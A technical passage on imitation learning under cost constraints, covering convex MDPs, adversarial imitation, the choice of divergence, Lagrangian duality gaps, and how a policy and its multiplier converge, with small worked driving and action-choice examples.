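Omissions are hard to avoid in realistic tasks. Fischer and colleagues base their highway cost on a safety index that combines the distance to another vehicle with how fast that distance changes. The car observes only the nearest vehicle ahead and behind in each lane. For a vehicle in another lane, the index ignores speed along the road, so it doesn't account for how quickly a car is approaching in the lane the agent is about to enter. Fischer and colleagues also state that they do not formally prove that a controller that obeys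 the index stays within the safe set, which is one of the conditions for a valid index.

Their cost can also fall to −0.1 in safe steps, a floor they chose to keep the policy from becoming too conservative. Without discounting, ten steps at −0.1 offset one step with a cost of 1. Markov's inequality and the bound B/γ^T both require nonnegative costs, so neither applies directly to this cost.

Thananjeyan and colleagues use a simple label for unsafe states because it is easier to provide than a carefully shaped cost. They add that specifying the constraints exactly is often impossible when the agent observes camera images. One of their examples is a robot that must take a milk carton out of a fridge without tipping it over. If the label covers collisions with the shelves but not spilled milk, a policy that knocks over the carton every time can still satisfy the constraint.

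## Imitation as an objective

Recordings of an expert taking a milk carton out of a fridge show that the carton should stay upright, even if nobody has labelled spills as a cost. In imitation learning, closeness to the expert replaces return as the objective. Leaving cost limits aside, the problem is

minimise D(ρ‖ρ_E) over the valid occupancy measures ρ

where D is a divergence, a non-negative measure of difference that is zero when ρ = ρ_E. Since ρ_E is itself valid, a perfect imitator brings D to zero.

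Return is linear in ρ, so some corner of the polytope is always optimal. The divergences in this section are convex in ρ, with one important exception, and a convex function can have its minimum anywhere in the polytope, including the interior. Zahavy and colleagues use the name convex MDP for any problem that minimises a convex function over the polytope of occupancy measures. Maximising return is the special case in which the function is linear. Pure exploration, which spreads the learner's time as evenly as possible over states and actions, is another case.

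### Why a fixed reward may not be enough

In the two-action problem, no fixed reward is maximised only by a policy that matches the expert's p = 0.6. If the rewards for the two actions differ, the optimal policy always takes the action with the higher reward, and if they are equal, every policy is optimal. No multiplier could single out p = 0.3 for the same reason.

Zahavy and colleagues state this as a lemma. There are a Markov decision process and a convex function f for which no fixed reward r(s,a) satisfies

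arg max over ρ of ⟨ρ,r⟩ = arg min over ρ of f(ρ)

Every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but for some functions f no deterministic policy is optimal. The proof uses the example of the negative entropy Σ ρ log ρ, which in the two-action problem is lowest at p = ½. Therefore, only the set on the left contains a deterministic policy.

The lemma doesn't rule out a fixed reward when the expert is deterministic. A reward of 1 on every state-action pair the expert visits and 0 elsewhere is then enough. A policy can earn 1 at every step only by taking the expert's action in each state it reaches, so it never leaves the expert's path. The difficulty arises when the expert randomises or when the recordings mix the habits of several people.

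A fixed reward can also work if the objective includes a bonus for randomness. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that any strictly convex penalty on a policy's action probabilities is also strictly convex in ρ, which earlier work had doubted. The best policy is then unique, and a suitable reward can make it the expert's. In the two-action problem with an entropy bonus of weight 1, p = 0.6 is the only optimum when the reward for fast exceeds the reward for slow by log 1.5, or about 0.41. This is consistent with the lemma, because return plus entropy is not linear in ρ.

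### A reward that changes with the learner

Without such a bonus, the reward has to change during training. The Fenchel conjugate shows how. It describes a convex function by the planes that lie below it:

D*(w) = max over x of [⟨w,x⟩ − D(x)]

Here w has one entry for each state-action pair, and D* is unrelated to the dual optimum that had the same symbol earlier. The definition implies D*(w) ≥ ⟨w,ρ⟩ − D(ρ) for every ρ, which rearranges to D(ρ) ≥ ⟨w,ρ⟩ − D*(w). The right-hand side is a plane with slope w that never rises above D. If D is convex and has no jumps at the edge of its domain, the highest of these planes touches it at every point:

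D(ρ) = max over w of [⟨w,ρ⟩ − D*(w)]

*Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* (Nachum and Dai, 2020) gives the precise conditions and a table of common conjugates. Where D is smooth, the maximising w is the gradient of D at ρ.

Imitation therefore becomes a two-player problem:

min over ρ of max over w of [⟨w,ρ⟩ − D*(w)]

For a fixed w, the term D*(w) doesn't depend on the policy, so the learner only has to minimise ⟨w,ρ⟩. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward −w(s,a). But the best w depends on ρ, so the reward changes as the learner changes. (A cost limit fits the same scheme, with its multiplier as a further variable to maximise over.)

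A simple example is half the squared distance, D = ½ Σ (ρ − ρ_E)². Its conjugate is ⟨w,ρ_E⟩ + ½ Σ w², and the maximising w is ρ − ρ_E. The learner's reward is therefore ρ_E − ρ, which is positive for pairs the learner visits less often than the expert does. If the two-action learner always goes fast, the reward is −0.4 for fast and 0.4 for slow. If it always goes slow, the reward is 0.6 for fast and −0.6 for slow. At p = 0.6 both rewards are zero, so every policy is a best response.

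Zahavy and colleagues handle these ties by averaging. In each round, their method sets w to the gradient of D at the average of all earlier occupancy measures, then finds a best response to the reward −w. Starting from fast in the two-action problem, it chooses fast, slow, fast, slow, fast, so the average probability of fast after five rounds is 0.6. After K rounds, this average is within 0.6/K of the expert's probability.

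The general guarantee uses average regret, the amount per round by which a player's choices fall short of the best single choice in hindsight. The value of D at the average occupancy measure exceeds the smallest possible value by at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. With standard algorithms, this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K rounds. The policy player need not find a full best response in each round, because some algorithms achieve low regret with a single update per round.

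### Adversarial imitation

The method of Ho and Ermon obtains w by training a classifier. They derived it from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a cost function under which the expert does better than other policies. With an entropy bonus H for the policy and a convex penalty ψ on the cost function w, inverse reinforcement learning solves

max over w of [ min over ρ of (⟨w,ρ⟩ − H(ρ)) − ⟨w,ρ_E⟩ − ψ(w) ]

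The usual next step is to train a policy on the resulting cost. Ho and Ermon prove that the two steps together give the same policy as a single problem:

minimise ψ*(ρ − ρ_E) − H(ρ) over ρ

The cost function and the policy form a saddle point. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the cost function, and training on it recovers the policy. This policy is unique because the entropy H is strictly concave in the occupancy measure ρ. The penalty ψ on the cost function determines how the method measures distance from the expert.

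If ψ is constant, the policy must match ρ_E exactly. The learned cost function then consists of one Lagrange multiplier, w(s,a), for each constraint ρ(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a). Exact matching isn't practical with a finite set of recordings, because in a large environment the estimated ρ_E is zero almost everywhere, and the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from the data.

Ho and Ermon's choice of ψ leads to a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. Let q(s,a) be the probability it assigns to the pair coming from the learner. Training maximises

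⟨ρ, log q⟩ + ⟨ρ_E, log(1−q)⟩

Each pair can be treated separately. Setting the derivative of ρ log q + ρ_E log(1−q) to zero gives q = ρ/(ρ + ρ_E). Substituting this value back gives D_JS − 2 log 2, where D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D_JS = KL(ρ‖m) + KL(ρ_E‖m), with m = (ρ + ρ_E)/2

KL(x‖y) = Σ x log(x/y) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. (Many texts define D_JS as half this sum.)

Writing w = log q turns the result into the Fenchel form:

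D_JS = max over w < 0 of [ ⟨w,ρ⟩ + ⟨ρ_E, log(1−e^w)⟩ ] + 2 log 2

The learner's reward is therefore −log q, which is high for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the expert. In the two-action problem, a perfectly trained discriminator gives these values:

| Learner's p | q(fast) | q(slow) | Reward for fast | Reward for slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
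| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.61 |

In practice, both the policy and the discriminator are neural networks. Each round collects trajectories from the current policy, takes a gradient step on the discriminator, and improves the policy a little using −log q as the reward. The discriminator is never fully trained, so its reward only approximates the one in the table.

The complete objective has an adjustable entropy term:

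minimise D_JS(ρ,ρ_E) − βH(π), where H(π) = −Σ ρ(s,a) log π(a|s)

*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still gives the method in this form. The entropy term makes the optimal policy unique but moves it away from the expert's. In the two-action problem, the optimum is p ≈ 0.58 for β = 0.1 and p ≈ 0.53 for β = 1. Ho and Ermon set β to zero in all their tasks except a reaching task, where β = 0.001 gave a small but statistically significant improvement with four demonstrations.

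When β = 0 and the policy matches the expert perfectly, the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, so every action gets the same reward. *f-IRL* (2020) concludes that such methods cannot recover a reward function for the task. The final discriminator is almost useless without the policy.

Ho and Ermon tested the adversarial method on nine simulated control tasks. In most of the harder ones, the policy reached at least 70% of the expert's performance with every dataset size they tried. On the humanoid task it equalled the expert, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Behavioural cloning needed less data on the reaching task. The adversarial method used about as many runs in the environment as training the experts from the true reward did.

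### Divergences and test functions

Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler both belong to the family of f-divergences:

D_f(ρ‖ρ_E) = Σ ρ_E f(ρ/ρ_E), with f convex and f(1) = 0

Each term is a convex function of one entry of ρ, so the sum is convex. Setting f(u) = u log u gives KL(ρ‖ρ_E), and setting f(u) = −log u gives KL(ρ_E‖ρ).

The amount of curvature varies within the family. For a single entry of ρ, the second derivatives are:

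| Divergence | Second derivative |
|---|---|
| KL(ρ‖ρ_E) | 1/ρ |
| KL(ρ_E‖ρ) | ρ_E/ρ² |
| D_JS | ρ_E / (ρ(ρ + ρ_E)) |

KL(ρ‖ρ_E) is strictly convex wherever it is finite, but it becomes infinite if the learner visits any pair that the expert never visits. D_JS stays finite, and each such pair adds ρ log 2 to it, which is linear in ρ. Two learners that spend the same time on each of the expert's pairs therefore have the same D_JS, however they divide the rest of their time. They also have the same KL(ρ_E‖ρ), which is infinite if the learner misses any pair that the expert visits.

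These differences matter most when the learner can't represent the expert's policy. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a racing driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. A policy that draws its steering angle from a bell curve of fixed width can't do both. Minimising KL(ρ_E‖ρ) favours covering both sides, so the learner drives into the obstacle, whereas minimising KL(ρ‖ρ_E) favours picking one side. Ke and colleagues group the Jensen-Shannon divergence with those that cover both options, while *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) describes it as tending to pick one.

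Another kind of distance compares averages of test functions. Given a convex set W of functions w(s,a), it is the largest difference in average that any of them can reveal:

D_W(ρ,ρ_E) = max over w in W of ⟨w, ρ − ρ_E⟩

As a maximum of linear functions, D_W is always convex. Its conjugate is ⟨w,ρ_E⟩ for w in W and infinite elsewhere, so W limits which rewards the learner can face. If W contains every function with values between −½ and ½, D_W is the total variation distance ½ Σ |ρ − ρ_E|. (Total variation is also an f-divergence, with f(u) = ½|u − 1|.)

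Total variation is piecewise linear. In the two-action problem it equals |p − 0.6|, so the reward for fast is ½ when p is below 0.6 and jumps to −½ above it. The Jensen-Shannon reward changes gradually with p. With more actions, total variation also has flat pieces, where different policies are equally far from the expert. If an expert chooses among three actions with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the policies (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) are both at distance 0.1, and so is every mixture of them.

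For some sets W, D_W is curved instead of being made of flat pieces. Early apprenticeship learning used weighted sums of hand-chosen features, with the squared weights adding up to at most 1. D_W is then the Euclidean distance between the learner's and the expert's average features. Its graph is a cone with its tip at the expert's averages, straight along any ray from the tip but curved around it.

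A small W is easier to work with but may miss important differences. If the chosen features take the same values for fast and slow, D_W is zero for every p. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, two methods of this type did worse than random actions on a simulated four-legged robot.

### The cloning loss

The behavioural-cloning loss averages over the expert's states. With n_E(s) = Σ_a ρ_E(s,a), the expert's share of time in state s, it is

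B = Σ_s n_E(s) KL(π_E(·|s)‖π(·|s)) = −Σ ρ_E(s,a) log π(a|s) + constant

It is convex in the action probabilities π(a|s). To write it in terms of ρ, let n(s) = Σ_a ρ(s,a) be the learner's share of time in s. Then π(a|s) = ρ(s,a)/n(s), and

B(ρ) = −Σ ρ_E(s,a) [ log ρ(s,a) − log n(s) ] + constant

Now move ρ in some direction δ, which changes n(s) at the rate v(s) = Σ_a δ(s,a). The second derivative of B along this direction is

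Σ ρ_E(s,a) [ δ(s,a)²/ρ(s,a)² − v(s)²/n(s)² ]

If the learner's policy can't affect how often it visits each state, v(s) is zero and the loss is convex. This holds in the two-action problem, where B equals KL(ρ_E‖ρ). When the policy does affect state visits, the negative term can dominate.

Suppose an expert driver always drives directly to a junction and turns left there. The learner drives directly to the junction in half its runs. In the other half, it takes a side road that the expert never uses. From there it can either drive home or rejoin the expert's route at the junction. The table compares two such learners and the fifty-fifty mixture of their occupancy measures, ignoring discounting.

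| Learner | Junction visits per run | Left turns per run | Chance of turning left at the junction | Loss at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rejoins | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Always rejoins | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| Mixture | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 1.10 |

The mixture's loss is 1.10, but if the loss were convex it would be at most 1.04, the average of the two learners' losses of 0.69 and 1.39. The loss at the start is the same for both learners and the mixture, and behaviour on the side road doesn't affect the loss because the expert never goes there. Left turns stay constant along the line between the two learners, so the loss changes only through log n, which is concave because its second derivative is −1/n².

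The example needs a junction that the learner can reach by two routes. In a tree-shaped problem, where only one sequence of states and actions leads to each state, the time spent in a state is a fixed multiple of the time spent on the preceding state-action pair. The negative term for each state then cancels part of the positive term for that pair, so the loss is convex.

The loss also omits a comparison of the states themselves. KL(ρ_E‖ρ) splits into two parts:

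KL(ρ_E‖ρ) = B + KL(n_E‖n)

B can therefore be small even when the learner spends its time in very different states from the expert. Ke and colleagues show that, for episodes of T steps, cloning minimises the divergence between whole trajectories. This divergence is T times the average loss per step and is at least as large as KL(ρ_E‖ρ). So an average loss of 0.001 per step over 1,000 steps allows KL(ρ_E‖ρ) to be as large as 1.

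Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude from experiments on simulated robots that adversarial methods outperform cloning mainly because they match the expert's states. To separate this effect from the choice of divergence, they built an adversarial method for KL(ρ_E‖ρ), the divergence closest to the cloning loss. The reward in this method makes the comparison harder to interpret than they suggest when they call their findings conclusive. Its average is −KL(ρ_E‖ρ), but the reward for an individual pair is −(ρ_E/ρ) log(ρ_E/ρ), while the Fenchel form gives ρ_E/ρ. In the two-action problem at p = 0.3, their reward is −1.39 for fast and 0.32 for slow, so a policy update with this reward held fixed would move the learner away from the expert.

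## The saddle point when imitation replaces return

In the two-action problem, a learner that copies the expert perfectly incurs twice the permitted cost. To keep it within the limit, one adds the cost constraint to the imitation problem:

minimise D(ρ‖ρ_E) over the valid ρ, subject to ⟨ρ,c⟩ ≤ d

The Lagrangian charges for cost as before. Since the learner now minimises, the penalty has a plus sign:

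L(ρ,λ) = D(ρ‖ρ_E) + λ(⟨ρ,c⟩ − d)

The learner updates the policy to lower L and the multiplier λ to raise it. Since λ is now in units of divergence per unit of cost, it no longer depends on the scale of a reward function, though it still depends on the choice of divergence D.

### Policy, discriminator and multiplier

The Fenchel form of D contains a maximisation of its own. Substituting it into L gives a problem with three players:

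min over ρ of max over w and λ ≥ 0 of [ ⟨w + λc, ρ⟩ − D*(w) − λd ]

For fixed w and λ, the learner solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −w(s,a) − λc(s,a). The player that sets w looks for differences between the learner and the expert, and the multiplier λ changes in response to the learner's cost.

With the Jensen-Shannon divergence, w is log q and the learner's reward is −log q − λc. At p = 0.3, the ideal discriminator in the two-action problem gives a reward of 1.10 for fast and 0.45 for slow, before the cost penalty. A λ of about 0.65 cancels this difference, so p = 0.3 and λ ≈ 0.65 are in equilibrium.

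Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks this way. Each round of 2,000 steps follows the usual Lagrangian recipe, with the discriminator's output as the reward and an extra gradient step for the discriminator. Their limit is the expert's own average cost. A 2023 method by Cheng and colleagues, which they use as a baseline, has the same three-player structure but takes the limit as given. (Shao and colleagues print the entropy bonus inside the bracket that λ multiplies, but their algorithm adds it separately.)

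Zahavy and colleagues extend their game for convex MDPs to constraints that are themselves convex functions of ρ. They point out that the best reply to some policies is infinite. For example, no finite λ is best against a policy that exceeds a cost limit, so the multiplier has to be updated in steps. They mention a three-player version but don't analyse its regret.

When the cost limit is linear and ρ is fixed, the payoff is the sum of a term in w and a term in λ, so the regrets of these two players add. The earlier guarantee for averaged occupancy measures therefore still holds, provided that λ stays in a bounded interval that contains λ* with some margin.

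### What survives of the zero-gap proof

Let v(x) now be the smallest divergence of any policy whose expected cost is at most x. The earlier proof mixed the best occupancy measures ρ₁ and ρ₂ for two limits x₁ and x₂. The mixture still meets the averaged limit, because cost is still linear. Return was also linear, which made the mixture's return an exact average. A convex D gives an inequality in the direction the proof needs:

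D(αρ₁ + (1−α)ρ₂ ‖ ρ_E) ≤ αv(x₁) + (1−α)v(x₂)

So v is convex, and some straight line touches it from below at d. If the line has slope −λ*, then D(ρ‖ρ_E) + λ*(⟨ρ,c⟩ − d) ≥ v(d) for every valid ρ. The dual function g(λ) is the minimum of L over ρ and never exceeds v(d), so g(λ*) = v(d). The duality gap is therefore zero under Slater's condition for every convex divergence, including total variation.

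Slater's condition matters more here than it did for return. In a finite return problem, v is piecewise linear, so a finite optimal multiplier exists even at the tightest possible limit. With a curved divergence, v can become infinitely steep at that limit, and then no finite multiplier is optimal. With D = KL(ρ‖ρ_E) and a limit of 0, the only feasible policy in the two-action problem is "always slow", whose divergence is log 2.5 ≈ 0.92. For any finite λ, the policy that minimizes the Lagrangian still chooses fast with some probability, and g(λ) approaches 0.92 without reaching it. The duality gap is therefore zero, but there is no saddle point because no finite λ attains the dual optimum.

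The policy with slack must also have a finite divergence. If the expert always goes fast, KL(ρ‖ρ_E) is infinite for every policy that ever goes slow, which includes every feasible policy. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem because it never exceeds 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39. It also lets us bound the multiplier without knowing the optimum. By the earlier argument, a policy ρ̄ with slack ξ gives λ* ≤ D(ρ̄‖ρ_E)/ξ ≤ 1.39/ξ.

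Sometimes no policy meets the limit. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) argues that this happens with the hard constraints that recent imitation methods impose, and that it can destabilise training. If going slow had a cost of 0.4 and the limit were 0.3, for example, every multiplier update would raise λ by at least 0.1η, so λ would grow without bound. Andrews and colleagues add a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, which drives the policy towards the solution of the closest feasible problem. They illustrate this with a toy driving task that limits total acceleration and also has to protect pedestrians.

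### Where the proof fails: the cloning loss

The cloning loss B is convex in the action probabilities, but expected cost is not linear in them. Writing the problem in terms of ρ makes expected cost linear, but B may no longer be convex. Neither choice of variable guarantees a convex problem, so the problem can have a duality gap.

The earlier junction provides an example. The expert drives directly to the junction and turns left. Suppose that the direct road costs 1, a left turn costs 1, driving home from the side road costs 0.5, and everything else is free. The expert's cost is 2 per run, and the limit is 2/3. The learner takes the direct road with probability x and turns left at the junction with probability y, so its cloning loss is −log x − log y. What it does on the side road doesn't affect the loss, but it does affect the cost:

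| After taking the side road | Expected cost | Best policy under the limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejoin at the junction | x + y | x = 1/3, y = 1/3 | 2.20 |
| Drive home | 0.5 + x(0.5 + y) | x = 1/9, y = 1 | 2.20 |

The smallest loss within the limit is therefore log 9 ≈ 2.20. The dual function peaks at about 2.12, where λ ≈ 3.92, which leaves a duality gap of 0.08. At this λ, the learner has two best responses. One rejoins at the junction, with a cost of 0.51, and the other drives home, with a cost of 0.75. No policy with a cost between these values is a best response at any λ, so if a learner solves each inner problem exactly, its cost will keep jumping between values below and above the limit of 0.67.

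Averaging the two occupancy measures doesn't recover the constrained optimum. The mixture that meets the limit exactly has a loss of 2.46, which is higher than the optimal loss. Averaging recovered the optimum in the return problem because return is linear in the occupancy measure.

The gap disappears when B is convex, as in problems with one state or a tree of states. Many methods add a cost term to the cloning loss without checking whether B is convex. *OSIL* (2026), for example, trains on recorded data with the sum of a cloning term and a learned estimate of future cost, balanced by a fixed parameter α. In a problem like the junction, small changes in such a weight could make the policy's cost jump.

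### Exponential tilting in the two-action problem

With a convex divergence, the price has a much gentler effect. For D = KL(ρ‖ρ_E), the Lagrangian of the two-action problem is

L = p log(p/0.6) + (1−p) log((1−p)/0.4) + λ(p − 0.3)

Setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives p/(1−p) = 1.5e^(−λ), or

p(λ) = 0.6e^(−λ) / (0.6e^(−λ) + 0.4)

The learner starts from the expert's policy, multiplies each action's probability by e^(−λc), and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Kwon and colleagues' A-Lag correction has the same form, but it uses predicted costs and starts from a trained policy instead of the expert's.

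The policy meets the limit when 1.5e^(−λ) = 3/7, so λ* = log 3.5 ≈ 1.253. Its divergence from the expert is 0.3 log 0.5 + 0.7 log 1.75 ≈ 0.184. Substituting p(λ) into L gives the dual function

g(λ) = −log(0.6e^(−λ) + 0.4) − 0.3λ

| λ | Best p | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.177 |
| 1.253 | 0.300 | 0.184 |
| 1.5 | 0.251 | 0.178 |
| 2 | 0.169 | 0.131 |

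With imitation as the objective, the best response changes gradually as λ increases, moving from the expert's behaviour towards "always slow" and passing through p = 0.3. It jumped from p = 1 to p = 0 at λ = 1 when the objective was return.

### One policy at the right price

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the general result as their Proposition 3.4. They consider return minus a convex function f(ρ), and imitation is the case with zero reward and f = D. If f is strictly convex and Slater's condition holds, then

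the solutions of the constrained problem = the solutions of the unconstrained problem with an extra cost of λ*c

By the saddle-point inequalities, every solution ρ* of the constrained problem minimises L(ρ,λ*). If L is strictly convex in ρ, then ρ* is the only minimiser, because the average of two different minimisers would have a lower L than either, which is impossible. Without strict convexity, L(ρ,λ*) may have other minimisers that don't solve the constrained problem.

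So a designer who knows λ* can discard the limit and train a single policy with λ fixed at λ*, with no averaging and no mixture to store. But the designer cannot also fix the discriminator. In the two-action example, the optimal w gives fast a loss 1.253 lower than slow's, and the penalty λ*c is higher for fast by the same amount. With both fixed, the two actions have equal totals and every policy is a best response, as in the return problem. The best response is unique only when w adapts to the learner, because the curvature of D enters only through the maximisation over w.

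Uniqueness also makes the dual function smooth. When two policies with different costs tie, g has a kink. When the best policy ρ_λ is unique, g has a gradient, and that gradient is the excess cost that the ordinary multiplier update already measures:

g′(λ) = ⟨ρ_λ,c⟩ − d

Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, prove this for return with an entropy bonus of weight τ. They also bound how fast the gradient can change, which determines how large a step in λ is safe. *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) obtains a similar bound and notes that it fails without the entropy term.

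Ying and colleagues' bound on how fast the gradient changes with λ is very loose. For a problem with one state, two actions, one constraint, τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 28 million per unit of λ, in discounted totals, while the true maximum is 250. Their proof also requires every policy to spend at least a fixed share of its time in every state.

Even when the dual is smooth, a small error in its value can leave a larger error in the policy. Ying and colleagues show that an error of ε in the dual value can correspond to errors of order √ε in the objective and the constraint. In the two-action example, the slope of p(λ) at λ* is −0.21. A multiplier 0.1 too low puts the dual value only 0.001 from its optimum, but the resulting policy exceeds the limit by about 0.02.

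*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption about visiting every state. Its algorithm makes K policy updates for each adjustment of λ, then trains one policy from the start at the final λ and returns it. This last step relies on the policy being unique at each λ. If the initial policy is good enough, the number of policy updates needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε^(2+3/2^K). That is 1/ε^3.5 for K = 1 and about 1/ε^2.4 for K = 3, compared with 1/ε^6 for the regularised method of Ding and colleagues.

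These benefits require the policy to respond to each λ. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that if the policy is frozen, the multiplier's exact response is zero when the cost is within the limit and as large as possible when it isn't. An algorithm that barely updates its policy between changes in λ benefits little from the smoothness of g.

### Why the search settles

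In the return problem, simultaneous gradient steps on p and λ circled the saddle point because the Lagrangian had no curvature. With D = KL(ρ‖ρ_E), the equations become

dp/dt = −[log(p/0.6) − log((1−p)/0.4) + λ] and dλ/dt = p − 0.3

Let D′(p) be the derivative of the divergence. The squared distance from the saddle point now changes at the rate

−2(p − 0.3)(D′(p) − D′(0.3))

Because D is strictly convex, D′ increases with p, so the rate is negative whenever p differs from 0.3. The pair therefore never moves away from the saddle point.

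How it approaches depends on the curvature there, which is 1/0.3 + 1/0.7 ≈ 4.76. This is the friction term in Stooke and colleagues' equation for a mass on a spring. Close to the saddle point, deviations are sums of terms that change as e^(rt), where r solves

r² + 4.76r + 1 = 0

The solutions are r ≈ −0.22 and r ≈ −4.54. Both are real and negative, so the policy and the multiplier converge without oscillating. The policy quickly adapts to the current multiplier, and then both move slowly toward the saddle point. With a step size of 0.1, the remaining distance halves about every 31 steps.

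A fast multiplier can bring back some oscillation. If λ moves α times as fast as p, the final 1 in the equation becomes α, and the solutions are complex when α exceeds about 5.7. Then p and λ overshoot, but the oscillation still dies out.

Earlier methods had to add curvature. The regularised method of Ding and colleagues added an entropy bonus and a quadratic penalty on λ, and the penalty pushed the policy's cost above the limit. An imitation objective has its own curvature, which provides damping without introducing this error.

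This argument assumes that the algorithm updates ρ. In a problem with several states, practical algorithms update the action probabilities instead, and L is generally not convex in those. Müller and colleagues have the same difficulty in the return problem, where their regularised Lagrangian is strictly concave in the occupancy measure but not in the policy. They still prove that the last policy converges in finite problems with exact values, but their proof relies on a particular policy update and on regularising λ as well.

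### The divergence decides how behaviour changes

In the two-action problem, every divergence discussed here gives p = 0.3, because the closest feasible policy is at the limit. With three actions, many policies have an expected cost of exactly d, and the divergence chooses among them. Suppose the actions cost 1, 0.5 and 0, the expert chooses them with probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the limit is 0.3. The expert's expected cost is 0.6. The closest feasible policies are:

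| Distance from the expert | Cost 1 | Cost 0.5 | Cost 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(ρ‖ρ_E) | 0.122 | 0.356 | 0.522 |
| D_JS | 0.143 | 0.313 | 0.543 |
| KL(ρ_E‖ρ) | 0.160 | 0.280 | 0.560 |
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 |

The first row is exponential tilting with λ* ≈ 2.15. For KL(ρ_E‖ρ), the solution divides the expert's probabilities instead:

ρ(a) = ρ_E(a) / (1 + λ*(c(a) − d))

Here λ* = 15/7, and the three divisors are 2.5, 1.43 and 0.36. Division leaves the highest-cost action with 40% of its original probability and the middle one with 70%, while exponential tilting leaves them with 30% and 89%. Total variation depends only on how much probability moves, so its solution shifts 0.3 from the highest-cost action to the zero-cost one and leaves the middle action's probability unchanged. This shift reduces expected cost the most per unit of probability moved.

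The difference between division and exponential tilting grows with an action's cost. Compare an action whose cost exceeds the limit by 10 with one whose cost equals the limit, at λ = 2. Division reduces the first action's share relative to the second by a factor of 21, and exponential tilting reduces it by a factor of about 500 million. KL(ρ‖ρ_E) therefore suits a designer who wants the learner to nearly abandon the expert's most dangerous habits, while KL(ρ_E‖ρ) keeps more of the expert's variety, including dangerous actions.

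All four policies satisfy the same limit, so expected cost is no basis for choosing between them. The choice of divergence is part of the safety specification. If the action with cost 1 is a collision, a designer who picks KL(ρ_E‖ρ) accepts 60% more collisions than one who picks total variation.

### Many states

With several states, the learner can't adjust each probability separately, because its occupancy measure must satisfy the flow constraints. These are also linear, and each gets its own multiplier V(s). *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) writes the linear program for the return problem the same way, with V for the flow constraints alongside λ for the cost limits. For D = KL(ρ‖ρ_E), setting the derivative of the full Lagrangian to zero gives

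ρ(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) · exp( −λc(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s) )

after absorbing a constant into V. Up to that constant, V is the learner's value function for the reward −w − λc, that is, the discounted reward it expects to collect from state s. An action that is free now but leads to expensive states has a low E[V(s′)], so the learner takes it less often. When there is only one state, the terms in V reduce to the rescaling factor of the two-action example.

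Finding V requires solving the flow constraints for the whole problem. A related objective has a simpler solution. It compares actions only, on the learner's own states:

R(ρ) = Σ ρ(s,a) log( π(a|s) / π_E(a|s) )

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour include this relative entropy among the penalties that are strictly convex in ρ. The cloning loss also compares only actions, but it averages over the expert's states and reverses the order of the two policies. Together, these two differences restore convexity, so the duality gap is again zero and the policy is unique.

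For a fixed λ, minimising R plus the cost penalty is an entropy-regularised reinforcement learning problem with reward log π_E(a|s) − λc(s,a). *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (2022) uses the fact that such a problem has a unique optimal policy, which a standard policy gradient method can approximate to any accuracy. The policy is again a tilted version of the expert's:

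π(a|s) = π_E(a|s) · exp( −λc(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s) )

Here V(s) is the number that makes the probabilities in state s sum to one. Suppose an expert chooses between a bridge and a road with equal probability. The choice has zero cost, but crossing the bridge at the next step has a cost of 1. Ignoring discounting, V is −λ at the bridge and 0 on the road, so at λ = 1 the learner chooses the bridge with probability 0.27. A-Lag uses only the immediate cost, so it would leave this probability at one half.

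Computing R requires π_E in every state the learner visits, but recordings supply it only along the expert's own path. Elsewhere, a designer has to guess it using a cloned policy, and the learner is likely to visit such states when it avoids the high-cost parts of the expert's route.

### Flat divergences

A convex divergence without curvature closes the duality gap but keeps the other difficulties of maximizing return. With total variation, the two-action Lagrangian is |p − 0.6| + λ(p − 0.3). The best response is p = 0.6 when λ < 1 and p = 0 when λ > 1. At λ* = 1, every p from 0 to 0.6 gives L = 0.3, so all of these are best responses, and the half above 0.3 break the limit. The dual function has a kink at λ* and the search has no damping, so averaging is again necessary.

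This can also happen when the constrained solution is unique. In the three-action example, only one feasible policy, (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), minimizes total variation. At λ* = 1, it has the same Lagrangian value as the expert's policy, whose cost is twice the limit.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is flat in this sense only on the pairs missing from the expert's data. With one cost limit, this has little effect. Any two best responses at λ* must agree on the expert's pairs, since otherwise their average would be better than both. They then have the same divergence and the same value of L, so if λ* is positive, they also have the same cost. The constrained solution is one of these best responses, so all of them meet the limit, though they may behave differently outside the expert's data.

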